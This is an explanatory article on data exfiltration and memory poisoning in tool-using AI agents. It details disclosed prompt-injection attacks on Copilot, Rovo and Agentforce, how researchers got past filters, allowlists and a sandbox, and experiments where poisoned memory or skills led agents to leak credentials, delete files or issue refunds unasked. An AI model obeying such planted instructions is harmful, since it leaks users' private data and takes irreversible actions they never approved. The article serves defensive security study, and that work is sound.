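# Data leaks and persistent compromise in tool-using AI agents

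## What is a tool-using agent, and how can outside text take control of it?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so the model can call tools, see the results and continue until it finishes a task. Agents now write code, browse the web and answer email. Most of this work involves reading text that strangers wrote, and much of it also involves the user's private data. This combination creates two security problems. Text that an agent reads can make it send private data to someone with no right to it, which security researchers call exfiltration. The text can also leave an instruction in the agent's memory or settings that changes what the agent does weeks later. Getting false or malicious content into an agent's stored data is called memory poisoning.

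### Model, harness and session

One example of a tool-using agent is the email assistant that Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) built for their experiments on memory attacks in *Trojan Hippo*. It has tools to read the whole inbox, search it, and send, reply to and forward messages. The language model itself only takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls and can enforce rules.

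*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and an email assistant works in much the same way. Suppose the user asks whether the landlord has written back about the lease. The harness builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's question. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case a search of the mailbox for the landlord's name. The harness runs the search, appends the messages it found to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer, and Bolin notes that a single question can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

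A model's context is all the input it receives in one call, and its context window is the maximum length of that input. When the user asks a follow-up question, the harness resends the earlier conversation with it, including tool results. An email that the assistant opened to answer the first question is therefore still in the input for the fifth. When the history grows too long for the window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

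A session is one run of the agent with a fresh context. When it ends, only stored state survives: memories, instruction files, settings and skills. Skills are installable packages of instructions that give an agent a new ability. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* instead uses "session" to mean the log of everything that happened, which is kept outside the model's context window and survives a crash of the harness. The article also mentions a memory tool that lets Anthropic's model, Claude, write notes to files for use in later sessions, and those notes are a form of stored state.

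The line between model and harness matters for security. If the harness checks every outgoing message against the user's address book, the check runs every time because it is code. If the same rule is written into the prompt instead, the model reads it as text and usually, but not always, follows it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, which the agent then follows as if they came from its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Before that, researchers had mostly thought of the attacker as the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can add text to a document can attack an application that fetches it. An attacker can leave the text on a public page for a search to bring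 up, or email it to the victim. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications.

The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email are all "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Willison, a programmer who writes widely on AI security, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. If a site pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command, the visitor can type in commands of their own and the database will run them.

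The analogy helps explain the problem but is a poor guide to whether it can be fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that parameterised queries properly fix SQL injection. The site sends the database its command and the visitor's input separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and that process doesn't treat a sentence from the user as a different kind of input from a sentence in a job applicant's CV. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed the way SQL injection can be.

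Harnesses also label each part of the prompt with a role, and developers train models to give more weight to text with a higher role. Bolin lists the roles Codex uses in its initial prompt, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But this training is a weaker safeguard than a rule in code. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when its label gives a different role.

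Models ignore many injected instructions, and how many has to be measured. The argument from architecture is that this resistance is not guaranteed. Training can make models obey injections less often, but it does not give them a boundary that an attacker's text cannot cross.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had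 permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

The compiler had permission to access that file and did so on behalf of a user who didn't. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of whoever ran it, and had no way to keep them apart. A program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority like this is called a confused deputy.

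An email assistant is in the same position. A stranger cannot open the user's mailbox, but the assistant can, and it reads what the stranger sends. Hardy's solution to Tymshare's problem was to replace file names with "capabilities", unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. Users could then pass the compiler only the rights they already had. David C doubts that anything similar would work inside a language model, and calls such models "inherently confusable". If he is right, the sensible course is to limit what a confused model can do.

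In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain why limiting an agent is harder than limiting a compiler. In conventional software, programmers fix in advance which parts of a program call which others, and they keep that logic apart from untrusted data. An agent works out its next step while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. It also needs outside information to be useful. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between informing a decision and authorising one. A retrieved document may supply facts for a report, but that does not give it authority over who else receives the report.

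### What the attacker can and cannot do

Most of the evidence on these attacks rests on one threat model, a set of assumptions about who is honest and what the attacker controls. In Piet and colleagues' version, the user and the agent's developer are honest, and the attacker controls only content that the agent reads. For the email assistant, the attacker can send a message and choose its sender name, subject and body. The attacker cannot change the agent's code or standing instructions, write directly to its memory, break into the user's account or forge mail from the user.

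Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agent's instructions, its tools and the design of its memory, but not the model's weights. They assume this because anyone can set up a similar agent and experiment on it, and because a defence that holds against an informed attacker should also hold against one who knows less. The attacker gets little feedback, though, and only learns that an attack worked when stolen data arrives.

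*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, allows the attacker even less. The attacker adds one piece of text to one tool result, then does nothing more while the agent works through ordinary tasks. Earlier research on memory poisoning often let the attacker write to the memory store directly, or made the user the attacker. Piet and colleagues consider both less realistic for an assistant that serves an honest user. Success rates from those studies are weak evidence of what a stranger could do with an email.

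Many of the experiments also use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office-workspace settings. It records how often attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

### Three conditions for a leak

Hijacking an agent does not by itself get any data out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" names the three things that together make a leak possible:

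- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- an outbound channel, meaning any agent action whose effects an outsider can observe.

An inbox contains both private data and untrusted content, since it holds the user's correspondence and anyone with the address can add to it. If the assistant can also send mail, it has the third element, a way to send data out. Users often combine all three without noticing. Willison blames the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, for encouraging people to combine tools from different suppliers that are each harmless enough alone. A single connector can also provide all three. The official MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public issues, which anyone could file, read private repositories, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

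This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An assistant that cannot reach the outside world cannot send the mailbox to a stranger. It may still do damage that the trifecta does not test for, such as giving its user a false summary of an email or deleting something. An outbound channel is also easy to overlook, because Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image.

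### What memory adds

When an agent has memory, the three conditions don't all have to occur in the same session. An assistant might read a malicious email in January and learn about the user's income in March. If something from the email is still in its memory by then, it can have both available in the same session.

Yang and colleagues write the process in symbols. Let x_t be the user's request in session t, and let τ_t be the full record of that session: the request, every tool call, every result and the final answer. Let M_t be the agent's memory once session t is over. Memory starts out empty, or with whatever history the experimenters load into it. Then

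M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)

In words, the memory after a session is what an update process U makes of the earlier memory and the record of the session. U might pick out facts, merge them with old ones, link them or write a summary, depending on the product. At the start of a session the agent looks things up:

c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

The context c_t that the agent retrieves depends on the contents of memory at the end of the previous session and on the user's current request. The retrieval process ρ can be as simple as a search for the stored entries most similar to the request. The harness adds c_t to the request, the agent acts, and U writes to memory again.

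An attacker's text can enter an agent's memory and return to the model in a later session. If the text arrives as a tool result in session 5, it becomes part of τ_5, and if U keeps some version of it, that version is in M_5. In any later session, ρ may select it, and it then reaches the model alongside the user's own words, perhaps reworded as a supposed user preference. Yang and colleagues describe an email that misrepresents the user as wanting invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that acts on this email may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may apply the supposed preference to every invoice from then on.

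The symbols simplify a little. In MemoryDojo the agent writes to memory only when a session ends, whereas an agent with a memory tool can write halfway through a task. The idea that an attack could persist across sessions by copying itself into memory is as old as indirect prompt injection, and Greshake and colleagues noted it in 2023.

### Confidentiality, integrity and taint

Exfiltration violates confidentiality, the property that information reaches only people with a right to it. Memory poisoning violates integrity, the property that data and behaviour change only as someone with the authority to change them intended. The January email violates integrity first and does not violate confidentiality until March.

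Taint is a mark on data, or on a whole session, recording that it has been exposed to untrusted content. Piet and colleagues therefore call the assistant's inbox-reading tools "taint sources." A harness can act on this mark. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. A harness can apply this rule only if it tracks whose text the session contains. Information-flow control takes the idea further, with software that uses labels for data's secrecy and trustworthiness to decide where the data may go.

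Industry guidance now treats poisoned memory as a separate risk. OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for its lists of web vulnerabilities, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 after consulting more than 100 experts. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), ranks the hijacking of an agent's goals first and "Memory & Context Poisoning" sixth. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes the sixth entry as covering false content in both an agent's short-term context and its long-term stores, so it is somewhat broader than memory poisoning proper. The list reflects expert judgement more than incident counts, and its categories overlap, since one email can both hijack a session and poison memory. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) keeps them apart because the agent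 carries the untrusted input forward. Ending the session removes a malicious instruction that exists only in the context, while one in memory stays until somebody finds and deletes it.

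## Through which channels can an agent leak data?

An agent can leak data by sending it directly, as when an email assistant forwards the mailbox to a stranger. But many of the actions that let an outsider see an agent's data do not look like sending anything. In researchers' demonstrations, data has left commercial products through a picture in a chat window, a saved document and a request to look up a website's name.

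These outbound channels differ in what reaches the outsider, which may be a message, a change in a place the outsider can read, a request for a web address, a search or name lookup, or the later effects of a file or program the agent created.

### Messages and shared places

An agent can send text directly to an outsider in an email, chat message or calendar invitation. Messages are the easiest channel to police because the harness can check the recipient before anything goes out, but leaks can still pass unnoticed. A customer-support agent is supposed to write to strangers, so its reply to a customer looks like normal work even if it includes a sentence from another customer's file. Adding a guest to a meeting usually sends that guest the meeting's description, but the tool that does this might have a name like "update event", which doesn't suggest that it sends anything.

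An agent can also write data to a place that other people can read, such as a code repository, a support ticket or a shared document. An attacker can then read the data there without the agent sending it to anyone. Whether this is a leak depends on who has access. The agent may never see the access settings, and somebody may change them later. For instance, a note on a support ticket may look internal but be visible to the customer who opened the ticket. The GitHub connector that Willison criticised had this kind of channel.

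### Loading a web address

An agent can leak data just by opening a web page. To request the page, the browser sends the server an address, which can hold a lot of text after the site's name. Ordinary sites use this space for things like search terms. The server's owner can log the whole address, so an agent that puts private data in an address and opens it has sent that data to the server, even if the page that comes back is blank.

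An agent can leak data without a web-browsing tool, just by writing text. Many chat interfaces turn formatted text in an answer into images, which the user's browser loads as soon as the answer appears. According to the security company Zenity, the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a leak through image loading on a Bing agent on 18 June 2023.

EchoLeak, published two years later, used the same channel against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's data. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June, when Willison (2025) wrote about the findings.

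*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked. For each question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds relevant material to the model's context. The attacker emails the user from outside the company. When the user later asks about something else, such as earnings reports in Zenity Labs' example, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's real documents. It then follows the email's instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's address contains the private data, which the browser sends out when it tries to load the image.

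The user did not have to open the email or click on anything, which is what "zero-click" means. An ordinary question to Copilot was enough to trigger the attack. It could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, any documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia knew of no setting that an administrator could have changed to prevent it.

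Microsoft had several controls in place, and Aim's researchers got past all of them. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions missed the email. A filter meant to strip outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every form of link. The email could also stop Copilot from citing it as a source. The remaining control was a browser policy that allowed images only from a list of approved domains, most of them Microsoft's own. But a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains would fetch an outside address on request. The browser therefore sent the data to Microsoft's server, which the policy allowed, and that server passed it to the attacker.

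SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw has a critical score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for vulnerability severity. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to act.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, but this is debatable. Zenity points out that its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, had shown a zero-click compromise of the same product at Black Hat in 2024, and Zenity Labs says researchers had known the techniques behind EchoLeak for one to two years. Ravia argues that EchoLeak is new because earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to malicious content or tightly limited what data could leave. The age of the technique probably matters more to defenders than whether EchoLeak was first, since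 a well-known channel was still open in one of the most widely sold assistants.

In EchoLeak, the user's browser made the request that carried the data, while in Atlassian's Rovo, one of the agent's tools made it. Rovo works across Atlassian's products, including the ticket tracker Jira and the document store Confluence. The security company PromptArmor reported the leak to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and later described it publicly in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*.

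In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploads a backlog-management guide containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as it should. It then adds what it found to the attacker's web address and opens that address with its page-retrieval tool. The attacker reads the tickets and documents in the website's log. Rovo never asks for approval, and a user who reopened the chat would see sensible suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the leak.

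PromptArmor calls this attack zero-click too, although the user in the demonstration uploaded the file. The label fits better if the instructions arrive by another route that PromptArmor lists, such as a support ticket or a connected outside service. The attack could expose any data the agent could reach in Atlassian or through its connectors.

The leak still worked after an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting removed Rovo's ability to search but not its tool for opening search results. An administrator would naturally assume that turning off web search stopped Rovo from contacting outside websites. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images from its own answers, which gave it a second outbound channel of the kind used in EchoLeak.

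Atlassian assigned the report a case number and thanked PromptArmor. PromptArmor says it then followed up for more than two months without getting another reply, so it published the findings while the product was still vulnerable.

### Searches and domain-name lookups

An agent can leak data through its search queries, which go to whoever runs the search service. This is easy to overlook because the purpose of a search is to get information. A query that contains the names of two companies and the word "merger" may reveal to the operator something that neither company has announced. An attacker benefits only if they can see the queries, for example because they run the search tool connected to the agent.

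An agent can also leak data through a domain-name lookup, which is harder to notice. Before software contacts a site, it normally looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The lookup contains the site's name and can reach a server controlled by the domain's owner, who can record that name. If the name includes private data, the owner may receive the data before any page loads. A control that inspects links or page requests can miss this leak.

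Zenity Labs showed such a leak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records, and published it on 24 September 2026 under the name SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that many companies use Salesforce's standard public web form to collect potential customers' details, which go straight into the company's records. An attacker could enter hidden instructions in the form without logging in. When an agent later processed the new record as part of its normal work, it would follow the instructions, look up other records and leak their contents.

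Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes without requiring any employee to click on anything. The researchers said an attacker could have written the instructions to extract any data the agent's query tool could access. In a typical installation, that includes accounts and contacts.

SalesBleed used DNS to get around a Salesforce control that removed links to sites not on a list of trusted addresses. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August, about five weeks before publication. The company had dealt with a similar leak a year earlier. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce's September 2025 patches stopped Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. SalesBleed bypassed the same kind of control, which suggests that a list of trusted addresses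 prevents leaks only through the kinds of request that the software checks against it.

### Files and code that act later

An agent can also leak data by writing a script or web page that contacts an outside server after the agent has finished. The connection is made only when somebody runs the script or opens the page, possibly on a machine with network access that the agent never had. Monitoring the agent's own connections would not reveal the leak, because the agent didn't make the connection.

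Documents can have the same delayed effect, as one part of *ReLeak* showed. Simonovich (2026) disclosed this set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. It comes from the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security. All three attacks begin much as EchoLeak did, with an email that can sit unread until the user asks Copilot a normal work question that leads it to retrieve the message. The attacks need no click or extra permission, and Copilot can draw on any confidential data the user is allowed to see.

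Once Copilot has followed the email's instructions, the data can leave in three ways. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first, a leak through an image. The browser loaded the image through Microsoft's search engine Bing, which requested it from the attacker's server. This closely resembles what happened with Teams in EchoLeak, and Bing's domain was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025. An earlier attack on Copilot, SearchLeak, used Bing in a similar way but required the victim to click a link (The Next Web, *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*).

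The second channel was a file: the attacker's email could make Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document with a link that contained private data. Microsoft's servers sent the data out when they processed the file in the background in OneDrive or SharePoint. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the researchers' tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. A monitor that watched only the conversation would therefore have missed the leak.

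The third was Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers broke the isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft classed this flaw as critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Agent Builder can also use the code interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed that the flaws affected those agents.

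Cato reported the three problems between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the file channel on 11 November and the image channel on 15 November. It made the changes on its own servers, and its advisory says customers don't need to do anything.

### Did anyone attack Copilot users?

Some press coverage made ReLeak sound like an ongoing crime. On 5 December the technology site TechRadar published *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), whose headline also described a "new ReLeak campaign" seeking to steal victims' data. In security reporting, a "campaign" normally means a series of real attacks by one group.

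There is no public evidence of any such campaign. Cato's researchers built the attacks, and Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that they did so to look for vulnerabilities in AI systems and develop defences. They told Microsoft first and published 18 days after the last of the three fixes.

Somebody else may still have found and used the same flaws before then. Cato said on 3 December that it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. A line under Faisal's headline attributes to Microsoft the stronger claim that no customers were affected, but the article itself reports only Cato's statement. Microsoft's advice that customers need take no action concerns the fix and doesn't address whether attacks happened before it. Microsoft did address past attacks for EchoLeak. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company had found no evidence of exploitation, and Ravia reports that it had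 confirmed no customers were affected.

Cato's researchers used AI agents to help find the ReLeak flaws. Antipov reports that automated systems, under human direction, drew up test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next round of tests. Attackers can presumably do the same, so the skill of the researchers who found a flaw is little reassurance that others couldn't have found it.

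Databases of AI incidents can blur the same distinction. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards whose summaries are partly AI-generated. One entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), covers flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that let outsiders extract data through public forms. The entry describes how the company Capsule Security discovered the flaws, but it justifies its classification partly by stating that they "were exploited in practice". A count of thefts based on such entries could therefore include researchers' tests.

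### From a possible leak to an actual one

All four cases fit Willison's trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison had already seen this pattern in a dozen products by the time of EchoLeak. In each case, the model followed a stranger's instructions and ordinary software then failed to contain the result. That software was a list of approved domains and later a sandbox at Microsoft, a switch for web search at Atlassian, and a filter for links at Salesforce. A rule in code runs every time, but it covers only the channels its developers thought of, and it can have bugs.

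New features also add channels. Between EchoLeak and ReLeak, Copilot gained more abilities to act on a user's behalf, and two of the three ReLeak attacks used its ability to create files or run code. Cato said that "too little progress has been made" in the eighteen months between the two disclosures. Cato sells AI security products, as do several of the other discoverers. The technical findings are better supported than Cato's judgement, since Microsoft and Salesforce both issued fixes for the reported flaws.

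A disclosure of this kind proves that a leak was possible in a real product, but not how reliably the attack worked. An attack that works once in fifty attempts could produce the same screenshots as one that works every time. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the malicious email in response to questions on various topics, but does not say for what share of questions it did so. PromptArmor documents a single successful attack chain.

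Disclosures are even weaker evidence of how often criminals steal data this way. "No known exploitation" is informative only if somebody would have noticed, and these leaks leave little for the victim to notice. Rovo's chat history looked normal afterwards, and EchoLeak could keep the malicious email out of Copilot's list of sources. In Reprompt, another attack on a Microsoft Copilot, the attacker's server sent further commands after the first prompt. According to a Cloud Security Alliance article, inspecting the first prompt therefore could not reveal what data was leaving, and security tools on the user's device could not detect the leak. A company that hosts an assistant can search its own server logs, so Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than a customer's impression that nothing went wrong, although outsiders cannot check it.

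Counting disclosures doesn't solve the problem. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, within about ten days in July 2026, four research teams published ways of breaking AI agents. That number reflects how many people were looking and how quickly they found something. Researchers tend to pick well-known products and publish the attacks that succeed, so a product with no disclosures may be secure or may have had less attention. Severity scores don't help either, because they rate how much damage a flaw would allow.

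An agent can also leak data without an attacker by sharing more than it should, and a malicious instruction can stay inactive in an agent's memory until there is something worth stealing. A count of disclosures like these would not include either case.

The published dates give a rough estimate of how long users were exposed after the vendor knew of a flaw. For EchoLeak it was up to five months, and for SalesBleed seven to eleven weeks. Each ReLeak flaw stayed open for four to sixteen weeks after Cato reported it. Total exposure was longer, because the flaws must have existed for some time before anyone reported them. Rovo's users were still exposed when PromptArmor published its findings.

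## How does stored state change what an agent does?

An agent's behaviour can change even when its model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. The harness puts stored text into the model's context, and that text influences the output. Policy mutation is a change in an agent's behaviour caused by a change in its stored state, with the weights unchanged. In machine learning, a policy is the rule that links what an agent receives to what it does.

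### Same model and request, different action

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts this idea in a formula. With MemoryDojo's symbols, and without some of the detail, it becomes

y_t ~ f_θ(x_t, ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t))

Here y_t is what the agent does in session t, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. As before, x_t is the user's request and ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t) is what the harness retrieves from memory for it. The ~ means the output is partly random, so the same inputs can lead to different actions.

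An attacker who cannot change the model's weights θ or the current input x_t can still change the output y_t by altering the stored state M_{t-1}, provided that the harness retrieves the altered part.

Most policy mutation is harmless, and it is the reason people give agents memory. For example, a developer who corrects a coding agent's choice of tool wants the same request to produce a different result next time. The formula does not distinguish that correction from a false one that an attacker planted.

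The formula also implies that testing a model alone establishes little about how an agent will behave. A laboratory that tests a model with an empty memory has tested only one value of M. Two customers' agents may run that model but treat the same invoice differently because their memories differ. Retrieval also depends on the request, so an agent with a false entry about invoices can behave normally on every other task.

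An agent updates its memory from a record that includes its own actions, so if it follows a false preference once, it could store that action as further evidence that the preference is real.

### One invoice or every invoice

The stranger's email in Yang and colleagues' example falsely claims that the user wants invoices sent to an outside address. Suppose the user asks the assistant on Monday to file a new invoice, and the assistant reads that email while looking for the invoice.

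Suppose the assistant follows the email but stores nothing. It forwards Monday's invoice, the session ends and the email drops out of the context. The attacker has one invoice and can get another only if the assistant reads and follows the email again.

Suppose the assistant also saves a note that the user likes invoices copied to that address. A week later, the user makes the same request about a different invoice. The harness retrieves the note because it concerns invoices and gives it to the model as background about the user. The assistant then sends a copy of the second invoice to the address too, and may do the same with every later one. The attacker doesn't need to do anything more, and deleting the original email doesn't stop the copying.

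The damage can grow until somebody deletes the note. In a hypothetical case, if 50 more invoices arrive before then and the agent retrieves and obeys the note half the time, the attacker can expect to receive about 25 of them. The leak doesn't have to start in the first session. An agent might decline to forward Monday's invoice but still save the note as a "preference" and start leaking invoices a week later.

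### Capability, Identity and Knowledge

A preference is only one kind of stored state. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides stored state into Capability, Identity and Knowledge. The researchers worked with OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer with full system access and takes messages through apps such as Telegram. They put the number of deployed copies at more than 220,000.

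For each part, the table lists OpenClaw's files and one of the researchers' test cases. In all three cases, the agent declined the action before the poisoning and carried it out afterwards.

| Part of stored state | OpenClaw files | Contents | What followed from poisoning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The skills folder | Instructions and scripts for extra abilities | A skill did its advertised job while hidden code deleted the agent's workspace |
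| Identity | SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, AGENTS.md | Persona, values, the owner's profile, operating rules | The agent uploaded login credentials to an attacker's address that the profile listed as the owner's backup location |
| Knowledge | MEMORY.md | Facts, preferences and habits | A false record of routine refunds led the agent to issue refunds in bulk without asking |

Identity and Knowledge overlap. The false invoice preference could be stored in the owner's profile or in the memory file and have the same effect.

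The division is more useful for deciding how to check an entry. An owner can check a supposed history of refunds against the payment service's records, but only the owner can say whether a supposed preference is real, because there is no outside record of it.

The harness can run a stored script without the model reading the code. When it does, training the model to resist malicious instructions does little to protect against those in the script.

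### Files that load by themselves

Where an entry is stored also determines how often it reaches the model. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, people write instructions in files called CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes notes for itself in a separate memory folder. This note-taking is on by default in local sessions. At the start of each session, the harness loads the project's main CLAUDE.md in full and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first. The notes themselves reach the model only when the agent opens them.

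OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists the files that the harness inserts on every turn, including MEMORY.md and the four Identity files, but the agent has to search for its daily notes. The harness also supplies each skill's name, description and location, and the model opens the full instructions when a task seems to need them.

If a file loads automatically, its text is in the context whatever the user asks, so a false rule in it can affect every task. If the agent chooses when to read the file, the rule affects only tasks that lead the agent to open it, but agents open some files often. For example, a coding agent instructed to check the project's preferences file before starting work will read it nearly every time.

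### Why stored text gets more trust than a tool result

The invoice note has more influence than the email it came from, partly because of where the harness puts it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, gives tool results and quoted text no authority unless a system, developer or user message tells the model to follow them.

An email reaches the model as a tool result, so under these rules its instructions should carry no authority. Stored text comes back in a different position. OpenClaw's harness puts its files in the system prompt, and Claude Code's harness delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message just after the system prompt. If an attacker's text gets into one of these files, the harness in effect presents it as coming from the developer or the user.

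Anthropic describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration", and Claude does not always follow them. If a file in a shared project imports text from elsewhere on the computer, Claude Code normally asks the user before loading it. It usually doesn't ask about files in the user's personal configuration folder, on the grounds that the user wrote them. That reasoning fails if an agent wrote the file after reading a stranger's email.

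Storing text can also remove the evidence of where it came from. An email has a sender and a date, but a stored note that "the user prefers" something may have neither. An instruction that would look odd in a message about a lease also looks normal in an instruction file. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, so an instruction that is reworded when stored may pass for the user's own.

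In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents acted on false information more often when it was placed in MEMORY.md before the session than when it was introduced in the same conversation as the harmful request. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 acted on the stored information in 80% of tests and on the conversational information in 40%. Across four models, the averages were 90.8% and 70.0%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed almost no difference between the two rates, at 85.0% and 83.3%. The comparison also tests the claim only indirectly, because it is with a conversation, which normally has more authority than a tool result.

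An agent does not follow every instruction it finds in storage. Opus 4.6 acted on malicious instructions in a skill's written documentation in only 3.3% of tests. Wang and colleagues describe those instructions as out of place, whereas a false habit recorded in a memory file looks like something the file is meant to hold.

### What happened to a live agent

The main experiment in *Your Agent, Their Asset* measured how much poisoned state changes a working agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. They controlled all the accounts and used Stripe's test mode, so no real money moved.

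The researchers designed 12 scenarios. Six involved leaks, such as sending a passport scan or psychiatric notes to an outsider. The other six involved actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling customers' subscriptions or permanently deleting email. They tested each model on 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and averaged the results over five runs.

Each attack first planted false content, then made a request that could trigger the harmful action. These two steps took place in separate sessions, except in the 12 cases that planted information in the conversation. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The researchers looked for outside evidence of the action, such as an email arriving at its destination.

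| Attack success rate (%) | No poisoning | Capability | Identity | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 55.4 | 33.1 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 89.2 |
| Average | 24.6 | 68.3 | 64.3 | 74.4 |

Without poisoning, the agents took the harmful action in about a quarter of cases. Poisoning any one part of the stored state raised the average rate to between 64.3% and 74.4%. The unpoisoned rates varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, but the increases were much larger.

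The Capability column combines two different attacks. When the malicious part of a skill was a hidden script, the attack succeeded in 77.1% to 100% of tests, depending on the model. When it was text in the skill's documentation, success ranged from 75.0% for Sonnet 4.5 to 3.3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 resisted the text far better than the other models but ran the harmful script every time. Its 55.4% is an average of these two results, so it doesn't show the large difference between them.

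Half of the Knowledge cases also involve no stored state, since the false information was planted in the conversation. Leaving them out would not weaken the finding, because every model was at least slightly more likely to act on false information in the memory file than in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is structural, meaning it comes more from the agent's design than from any particular model. The increase in all four models and the success of scripts that bypass the model both support this. But the choice of model also mattered. With a poisoned Identity file, Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action more than twice as often as Opus 4.6.

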